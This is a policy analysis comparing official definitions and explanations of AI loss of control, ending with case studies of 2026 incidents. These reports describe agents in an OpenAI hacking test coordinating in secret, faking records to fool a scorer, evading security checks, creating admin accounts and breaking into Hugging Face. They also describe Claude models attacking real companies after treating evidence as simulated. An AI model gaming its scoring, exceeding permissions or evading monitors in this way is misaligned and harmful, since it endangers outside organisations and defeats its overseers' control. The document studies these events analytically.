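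In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give systems more freedom to act. Existing oversight does not reliably catch a model that pretends to share its makers' aims, schemes, or recognises when it is being tested. The panel also noted that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make later systems harder to control.

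Its suggestions for oversight are more precise than those of the summits. Evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because testing the model alone can miss what happens once it has permissions. Testing single agents also cannot reveal dangers that arise when several interact. The panel observed that putting a person at every step does not automatically improve results. People should concentrate on decisions that are uncertain, depend heavily on context, require ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked by machine. In the hospitals, staff would stop signing every order for gloves and use the time to review exclusive contracts and the stock of ventilator parts.

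The panel classes loss of control as a failure of alignment, alongside bias, deception and flattery. This leaves out gradual disempowerment. Yet the economic chapter cites a scenario in which, once AI can do more than about 80 per cent of tasks, output rises roughly tenfold while labour's share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero. The panel discusses this fall as a question of who gets the gains, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would regard it as a loss of people's control over their institutions.

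In September the panel published a brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, a definition close to the European code's. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that people could lose control when three conditions coincide: an AI's goal is misaligned, the AI is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment is too permissive to stop it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that all three were present that summer.

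The summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* traces misaligned goals to training and gives two examples, reward hacking and reward tampering. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted, as the purchasing agent did when it let spare parts run out. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the scoring itself, as the agent would have done if it had edited the finance office's spreadsheet. Both are cases of badly specified goals, but tampering also requires access that a careful employer could refuse.

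The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Layered safeguards might have kept the agents inside their test, and shared reports would help because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. But these practices mostly act on the AI's environment, and none changes how a model acquires its goals, which the panel regards as the more serious problem. Panel member Qinghua Lu acknowledged in the press release that the practices may not be enough and called for new ones that cover both the AI and the system around it.

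Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the diagnosis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the break-in was a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability rules already exist, and that the panel turned it into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". This is somewhat unfair, since the press release gives overlooked cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and a permissive environment as one of the three conditions. But the critics are right that phrases like "misaligned goal" leave out who chose the training method and who connected the test to the outside world. The two explanations are compatible, and liability would give a company a reason to act on both.

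### Guidelines from India, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

Few governments name a cause for loss of control in their own national documents, even though these don't need other countries' agreement. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include loss of control in a list of risks and recommend human oversight. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a threshold of training computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These duties would apply to a model that escaped control, whatever the cause. Japan's AI law of 2025 warns of crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, which mostly involve misuse.

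Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, comes closer to explaining why control is lost because its advice is practical. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, choose in advance when a person must approve an action, and watch for automation bias. The first measure implies that agents do harm when they have more access than their task requires, and the last implies that people come to approve actions out of habit. Together with the advice to keep kill switches on a separate system, these measures cover both active and passive loss of control.

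### Why the wording stays vague

Disagreement between countries about the cause does not seem to be the main reason these texts are vague. Chinese drafters wrote of self-awareness and European ones of self-reasoning, and a phrase such as "issues of control" accommodates both. But if disagreement were the main reason, texts by a single government should be much clearer, and South Korea's law and most of the American bills are not. The UN panel, whose members include scientists from China, the United States and Russia, also reached broad agreement on a report that connects loss of control with alignment. Officials in those countries may still disagree with one another, but their views do not seem to reflect a split between national scientific communities.

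A second explanation is that states can act together without agreeing on a cause. If an escape requires all three of the panel's conditions (a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment), removing any one of them prevents it, so governments that disagree about goals can still agree to secure the environment. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts fit this explanation well because they are specific about behaviour and fairly specific about tests. The New Delhi declaration does not fit, since it is as vague about what to do as about what might go wrong. Its vagueness is more likely due to the issue being a low priority.

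Vague explanations also let governments avoid arguing about who should act. If the cause is bad training, most of the work falls to a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. If the cause is that people rely on AI too much, every government that buys it needs to act, starting with its own ministries.

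## What systematic comparisons of the documents have found

Several research teams have compared large numbers of AI policy texts, either by sorting passages into categories or by comparing definitions. None coded the documents by the cause of loss of control described in them, which would be the most direct way to find out whether governments disagree about the cause. Their results still help show how much different governments worry about control, and whether a remedy is based on an explanation of the danger or on the powers an agency already had.

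### Chinese and American texts in 2024

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The documents included national policies, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, but not state and city laws or international declarations. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and assigned 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, to categories adapted from the AGORA archive. Two of them then independently rated how much the two countries' views overlapped in each category, and settled disagreements by discussion.

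| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

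The two countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Overlap was at least moderate for seven of the eight risks but only seven of the twelve approaches to governance.

Loss of control is not rated separately but falls under "dangerous capabilities", a category the researchers added to cover weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. The category's moderate rating comes mostly from chemical and biological weapons, where they found quite strong overlap. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, and much wider discussion of such models in the United States. If they had rated loss of control separately, the overlap would probably have been weak. The combined category hides this difference between misuse and risks that arise within the system itself, which *Assessing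 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing separately.

Chinese and American documents both treated weapons as a risk but tested for it differently. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology listed hazardous chemicals under content security, along with gambling and pornography. The test in President Biden's 2023 order was how much easier AI makes it to build a weapon than the internet already does.

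These results describe the spring of 2024, five months before TC260's first framework, so the sample contains none of that committee's warnings about a self-aware AI. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that President Trump later rescinded. Companies wrote nearly half of the Chinese passages but only 22 of the American ones, so some apparent differences between the countries may be differences between businesses and officials.

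A much larger comparison used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 texts. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that runs AGORA, describes how researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), each text received a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 kinds of risk, and good coverage required clear, specific references and several sentences of description.

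The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which worked on the project, reports that security weaknesses and governance failures were among the risks covered most often. Risks from several AI systems interacting, the centralisation of power, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort were among those covered least. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on the devaluation of human effort, so the limited coverage of that risk fits the general neglect of passive loss of control.

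However, the initiative warns that the collection is mostly American federal texts in English, and that the model tends to overstate how much documents cover. Length is also a poor measure of concern. In 2024, TC260 warned that an AI might copy itself and seize control, but the warning was only one sentence long and so would fail the test for good coverage.

### How bad a loss of control has to be

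In November 2025, Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research examined definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be. Some writers require a superintelligence, or at least a system more intelligent than people, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Definitions also differ on whether people lose control or oversight. The hospitals lost oversight of their purchasing agent when the finance office stopped reading its orders, though the agent might still have obeyed a command. Finally, definitions differ on whether the loss can be reversible. The European code does not require the loss to be permanent, whereas the 2025 International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control.

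Definitions from other industries were little help because they use "loss of control" for unrelated things. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean that someone has lost a radioactive source.

Stix and colleagues illustrate how much the definition matters with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers the incident because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was simple.

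They argue against the literal reading for two reasons. First, the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and deleting one database doesn't have that effect. This is a good legal argument. Second, the literature contains no concrete scenario as minor as this one. This is weaker evidence of what the drafters meant, because people who write about the future dangers of AI have little reason to describe a small mishap in detail.

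The claim about the literature comes from a review of 130 works. Stix and colleagues kept passages that described a chain of events or argued in detail for one, and that met at least one of four official or expert definitions. This left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic cost, half from published figures and half from their own rough calculations. They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

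Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a cost of $1 scores 0 and human extinction, which they price at $550 trillion, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional point multiplies the cost by the same factor. The scores divide the scenarios into three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easily contained, costing less than about $1.4 billion | 0 |
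| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, possibly at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American national risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold scores about 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. The eight bounded scenarios include failures of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics and a war. All four strict scenarios end in extinction.

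The taxonomy helps officials specify how severe a loss of control they mean, from a deleted database to the end of humanity. It also helps in interpreting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose wording now includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Those cases belong in the taxonomy's bounded category, and Stix and colleagues had found the 2025 wording unclear about them.

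The graph plots severity (how many people suffer and how badly) against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show harms that are severe but brief, or mild but irreversible. The hospitals' dependence on their agent, for example, might cost little in most years and still be very hard to reverse, yet it would score low on persistence.

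Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from the 12 scenarios, so its absence does not show that researchers seldom worry about it. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when it happened. That description fits gradual dependence better than it fits most of the scenarios they plotted.

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people deploy a system, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities and tendencies it would need to cause a loss of control. These limits would also help against what they call "pure malfunctions", ordinary faults that could occur even if every system had the right goals. Most official explanations focus on misalignment and cover such faults in much less detail.

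### Defining control before its loss

Chin and colleagues also criticise Stix and colleagues for leaving control undefined. Chin and colleagues base their own definition on setting and achieving goals, which leads to four requirements. People must be able to set and revise their goals. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals. The hospital board can still set goals, but it could no longer sense what was happening once the agent disabled the alert, and it lost capacity when the experienced buyers retired. A policy that treats the agent's goal as the only cause would leave both problems in place.

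The definition is so broad that it would be hard to put into law. It would cover a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check. Chin and colleagues accept that people could lose control in this sense long before AI existed, and they let the meaning of "reliably" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. The European code has the same problem with "reliably". Chin and colleagues' four requirements would work better as a checklist for a policy than as a threshold for reporting an incident.

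Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical version of this criticism. Their December 2025 paper applies STAMP, an accident model, and STPA, its companion method for analysing hazards. Engineers use both for systems in which people and machines work together. The analyst draws a loop in which a controller acts on a process through an actuator and learns the result through a sensor, then asks how each control action could become unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it isn't, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time.

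In the hospitals, the control action is an order to pause the agent. The finance director may never give the order because the alert is off, may give it after the agent has signed the contract, or may keep the pause in place so long that the ventilator parts run out. Only the first failure requires the agent to have interfered with anything. A law that requires a stop button provides the actuator, but the button is of little use if the sensor does not work or stopping is dangerous.

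Barrett and colleagues also warn that guidance from regulators may be too vague for operators to turn into working limits. For example, several Chinese texts require that humans keep the final say, but a hospital would still have to decide which orders need a person's approval, how long that person may take and what happens if nobody answers.

The paper analyses only a simple arrangement in which people control a system already in use. It does not try to solve alignment, and it leaves out groups of interacting agents. It also leaves out AI that changes its own training, so the analysis has little bearing on recursive self-improvement. The paper leaves open whether its approach would work for much more capable systems.

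### Different problems or familiar tools

*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025, *Politics and Governance*) argues that one reason the United States, the European Union and China prescribe different remedies is that they are trying to solve different problems. The paper studies how governments regulate algorithms that make or inform public decisions, such as those about welfare benefits or court cases, so its findings apply to loss of control only by analogy.

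The researchers used a method from the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who starts from a proposed solution and asks what problem it assumes. They chose prominent policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and interpreted them without counting or scoring passages. A different selection might have led to different findings, but the method can reveal assumptions that a count would miss.

| Jurisdiction | Problem | Typical response |
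|---|---|---|
| United States | An innovation gap: rules may hold back technology | Existing laws and agencies, voluntary frameworks |
| European Union | A trust deficit: people will not accept AI that threatens their rights | Binding duties in proportion to risk |
| China | A stability risk: algorithms may disturb social and political order | Controls on content, security assessments and monitoring |

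The main rival explanation is that institutions prescribe the tools they already have. On this view, an agency first looks for a power it can use, then describes the danger to fit it. Much of Mark and Morison's own evidence is compatible with this explanation. They trace the American preference for self-regulation to the Clinton administration's 1997 policy on internet commerce, and they describe the AI Act as an extension of European product-safety law. Chinese regulators had also supervised online content long before they wrote rules for generative AI.

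Mark and Morison also found that all three governments had recently softened their approach, although they still described different problems. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, days after it announced a €200 billion investment programme. China's 2023 rules on generative AI were noticeably less strict than the draft. This shift is evidence against the view that how a government describes the problem determines its response. Agencies' existing powers do not explain the shift either, since they stayed much the same. Competition for investment better explains how strict the rules are, but not why each government chose its particular kind of rule.

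The best evidence for the institutional explanation comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which examined 101 laws, strategies and guidelines from places that have no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU, Britain, South Korea and India, but not the United States or China. The study coded each relevant provision and recorded when a thorough search had found none.

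Four in five of the public bodies mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. South Korea's AI law contains no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only duty to report them found in South Korea is in the financial supervisor's voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the United Arab Emirates, the strongest evaluation duties are in central bank guidance on how financial firms should check their suppliers.

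Prohibitions follow the same pattern. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. They are most common where they could be added to existing criminal or online-safety law, and rare for dangers such as loss of control that had no such law.

The few texts that do restrict loss of control share no threshold or trigger:

- Emirati ethics guidelines oppose AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
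- New South Wales has a framework for its own agencies that covers limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The European code tells a company not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable.

Each of these looks like something its issuer was used to writing. An ethics guideline states a principle, and a government that buys software for its agencies sets conditions on what they may use. But supporters of the framing explanation could reply that the four texts also describe different dangers. A ban on deception suits a fear of hostile machines, and requiring human approval suits a fear of machines that act too quickly. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the institution and the description of the danger vary together.

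Better evidence would come from cases where only one of them changes.

| Case to look for | If the stated problem shapes the remedy | If agencies use the tools they have |
|---|---|---|
| An agency changes its explanation | Its remedies change soon afterwards | The old remedies stay and get new reasons |
| Two agencies accept the same explanation | They propose similar remedies | Each proposes its usual tool |
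| No existing power fits the named cause | The government creates a new power | The warning has no duty attached |
| Successive drafts survive | The explanation appears first | The remedy appears first |

TC260's move from self-awareness to rule-breaking as the cause of loss of control is the closest example of a changed explanation. The committee kept its older circuit breakers, as the institutional explanation predicts, but its newer emphasis on changing tests fits the new cause. Reported incidents may have influenced both the committee's explanation and its tests, so even this case doesn't establish that one led to the other.

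Among American bills, Hawley and Blumenthal's would have the Energy Department run classified tests, while Lieu and Moran's would let the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown. Each task suits the department, but the sponsors may have chosen the remedy first and then a department able to carry it out. Agencies whose mandates predate the debate would better show whether a mandate shapes an agency's approach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. If the American center kept testing mainly for those two after officials had become more worried about runaway agents, its existing mandate would be the more likely reason.

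The institutional explanation accounts least well for new powers. The European AI Office is a new body, and Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only evaluation body in their sample that could act on its results. The proposed American power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow would be another example if Congress enacted it. But such cases are rare. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues found, only four call for a test of whether people can stop or override a system. On present evidence, existing powers explain the legal form of most remedies better than any theory of how people lose control, though a government's view of the danger may still determine which risks it mentions.

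### Coding a translated text

A study that codes documents by cause would be especially sensitive to translation. One English version of TC260's 2025 warning adds causal links that are not in the Chinese text. A researcher using that translation would record self-awareness as a cause, while one using the Chinese text might record only that TC260 mentioned it. Both could apply the coding rules correctly and still reach different conclusions about China's view.

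Siddiqui and colleagues reduced this problem by working from the originals, but they did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a measure of how often people who independently code the same passages agree. Coders may easily agree on whether a text mentions bias, but would find it much harder to agree on whether it presents self-awareness as a cause, a symptom or one item in a list. A study of causes would therefore need to report inter-coder reliability.

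Schwab and colleagues had no fluent reader of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean on their team. They translated texts in those languages with AI assistance, translated the results back as a check, and asked experts to resolve any differences. They kept the original wording next to the English. Translating back catches many mistakes, but it can miss an ambiguity. For example, the Chinese phrase *ziwo yishi* can be translated as "self-awareness" and back again without any discrepancy, so the check doesn't show an English reader that the phrase can also mean consciousness of oneself.

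Schwab and colleagues group jurisdictions partly by whether their prohibitions use "shall not", "must" or "should", and place Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the "should" group. Where a text was translated from Hebrew or Arabic, that result depends on how the translator rendered a verb. The Emirates account for nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control in the sample, so an error there could change the overall findings. Coders could reduce this risk by having two people code the original and the translation independently, and by recording words such as "because" and "leads to" in a separate field.

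Even an accurate translation may not convey how much force a text has. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A researcher who codes such guidance as voluntary would be right about the law but would underestimate its effect on companies.

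## Real incidents of 2026 judged by each document's definition

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had meant its models to attack those organisations. Whether this was a loss of control depends on which official definition is used. The investigations that followed produced unusually detailed evidence about the cause.

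### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. In the ExploitGym test, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and return a secret piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI kept the agents in isolated environments and turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

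The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

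Many of these agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to inspect their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes that OpenAI had not set up the check, so the calculated flag would have earned full marks.

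OpenAI's technical report describes how long its staff took to understand what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the alert to agents using an internal service as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the run. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI paused the tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July. The new attack reached Hugging Face's private data and code between 11 and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. It then stopped the test, and by 23 July had shut down the research model and related models, except for one version that it found six days later.

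### Claude and the "simulated" internet

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public repository, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic tested this claim by restarting the model from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It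 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the record without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its error, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

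Anthropic attributes these incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Such behaviour can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

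### Six definitions applied to one attack

| Document | Does the Hugging Face attack count? | What decides it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework 2.0 (2025) | Doubtful | The agents obtained outside resources, but the entry also describes self-awareness and a struggle with people for control | Voluntary measures: regular tests, one-click control, circuit breakers |
| China's framework 3.0 (2026) | Yes, as out-of-control behaviour | Breaking rules and taking permissions to complete a task | Voluntary measures: monitoring, warnings, emergency response |
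| EU code of practice | Probably by its wording, doubtful as a systemic risk | Whether people could "reliably direct" the model | A report within five days if this was a serious cybersecurity breach and the rules cover the model |
| California's SB 53 | No as loss of control, doubtful as deception | No reported death or injury; the agents tried to fool automated checks | A report within 15 days if the deception rule applies |
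| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Acting against instructions and beyond the intended scope | Nothing yet; if enacted, compulsory participation in federal testing |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Probably not | Whether regaining control was "extremely costly or impossible" | Nothing, because the report creates no duties |

Under the European code, the main doubt concerns the word "reliably". OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once its staff understood the problem, but directing them was harder. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent at most. But of the 533 agents METR examined that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined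 in. The code does not specify whether reliability should be judged on average or in a particular situation, and a model can look reliable on average while being almost uniformly unreliable in one situation.

It is also uncertain whether one break-in affects the EU market enough to be a systemic risk, and whether the AI Act covers models during testing. The doubt about testing may be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI was already selling it. According to OpenAI, agents running on it also took private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the safeguards in the versions customers use.

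The attack falls outside California's rule on loss of control because nobody is reported to have been hurt. The rule on deception is harder to apply. METR found faked records of actions in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts, but the fakes were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. The agents seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, though they often wrote about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's. Those checks are arguably part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, since ExploitGym measures hacking. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law sets a high threshold for that.

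The Safety Report's definition probably excludes the attack because OpenAI regained control within days. To do so, OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research computing and remove the service that the agents had used, which was expensive but well within one company's means. The definition would therefore exclude an event that one of the investigators called "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence.

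The two Chinese versions differ because the later one, version 3.0, describes rule-breaking without requiring a struggle for power. TC260 published it two months after the attack and cited reports of models that had broken out of test environments, so the difference does not show that TC260 predicted the attack.

The Anthropic incidents fit fewer of the definitions. Version 3.0 and the Senate bill would still cover them, since the models used other people's systems to finish an exercise. California's deception rule would not, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The European code is harder to apply. The testers never specified which systems were off limits, so Opus 4.7 may have misunderstood an order rather than disregarded it, although it is hard to call a model reliably directed when it attacks a real company on a guess. Most of the definitions concern models that will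 not stop, but in the fourth incident an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found that it could not abort its task.

### How well the records show a motive

METR inferred motives from the reasoning that agents write out before they act. It had an AI model label every reason given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

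| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced the labels, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

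A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the labels are correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, concluded that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this part of its explanation, writing in September that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic's experiments are better evidence because they tested whether changing the supposed reason also changed the behaviour. METR could not run such experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

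All these events also took place in tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym to less than one per cent of their previous rate. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack an outside organisation, but better evidence of the risk from testing, since the outside organisations were real and had not agreed to take part.

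### Which of the four causes fits

Goal misspecification fits the Hugging Face attack best. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit a particular weakness, but the agents worked toward a passing score. The written instructions were clear, so the fault more likely lay in what earlier training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and received a reward. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

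Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also put more effort into making the cheat look honest because they thought a scorer would reject an obvious one. Stricter scoring alone might therefore have encouraged concealment instead of stopping the cheating.

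However, some agents risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments that might end their run or ruin their task, because the results would help others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought that score was already lost, as several did. OpenAI suggests another explanation. It had trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

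The evidence about training is weaker for the Claude incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on. The models were clearly trying to complete their exercises, but it is uncertain whether a badly designed reward taught them to ignore inconvenient evidence.

Power-seeking also played a part in the Hugging Face incident, as a means to other goals. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or login details, which would help with many tasks besides this one. Bostrom's theory predicts this even for agents that do not value power for its own sake. One way to tell whether an agent does is to see how it behaves once its access stops being useful. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into. When other agents found no connection,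 it seemed to lose interest in the attack, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The volunteers accepted the end of their own runs, which is evidence against a drive for survival.

Some evidence points the other way. On 19 July, agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research computers. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on the company's systems. METR studied events only up to 13 July, so its findings about motive do not cover this later activity. More access could have helped these agents cheat too, but establishing that needs a separate investigation.

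Neither company's incidents show whether the agents were conscious, because a conscious system and an unconscious one could have left the same records. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but models learn to write from human text, so this does not show that it felt anything. The investigators could explain what happened without assuming the agents had experiences. The agents did have something like the functional self-model that *ziwo yishi* may refer to. They tracked how much working time they had left, distinguished themselves from other agents with the same task, and considered whether anyone was recording their thoughts. These abilities made them better at cheating but did not give them a reason to cheat.

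### What a single incident cannot show

Gradual disempowerment is a change over years in who makes decisions, so one attack cannot confirm it or rule it out. The staff who let the June test continue after an alert failed to use the control they had. But people overlooked alarms long before AI existed, and one missed warning does not show that they now do so more often.

Repeated measurements could show this. A company could record how often its staff reject an agent's proposals, how long they spend on each one, and whether they could still do the work if the agent stopped. A government could collect the same figures across a sector, along with the cost of switching the systems off and the share of income that goes to workers. If people rejected fewer proposals, the agents might just have improved, so the company or government would need to compare the figures with the results of reliance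 drills.

Incident investigations could provide another measure. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days and received more than a thousand pages of AI-written analysis, which it could only partly check. The team judged it could not have done the work in that time without AI. If later investigators recorded how much of the evidence a person had read, the figures would show whether people were losing the ability to find out what AI systems had done.

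### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues OpenAI misled the public and endangered it badly enough to be a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A public nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so a court could decide it without defining loss of control or finding that a model had escaped anyone's control.

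California's complaint against OpenAI describes models that ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive monitors, but it blames the company. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's charge that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". A court can address that failure by ordering better isolation and monitoring, but the order would change the models' goals only if it also covered how OpenAI trains them.

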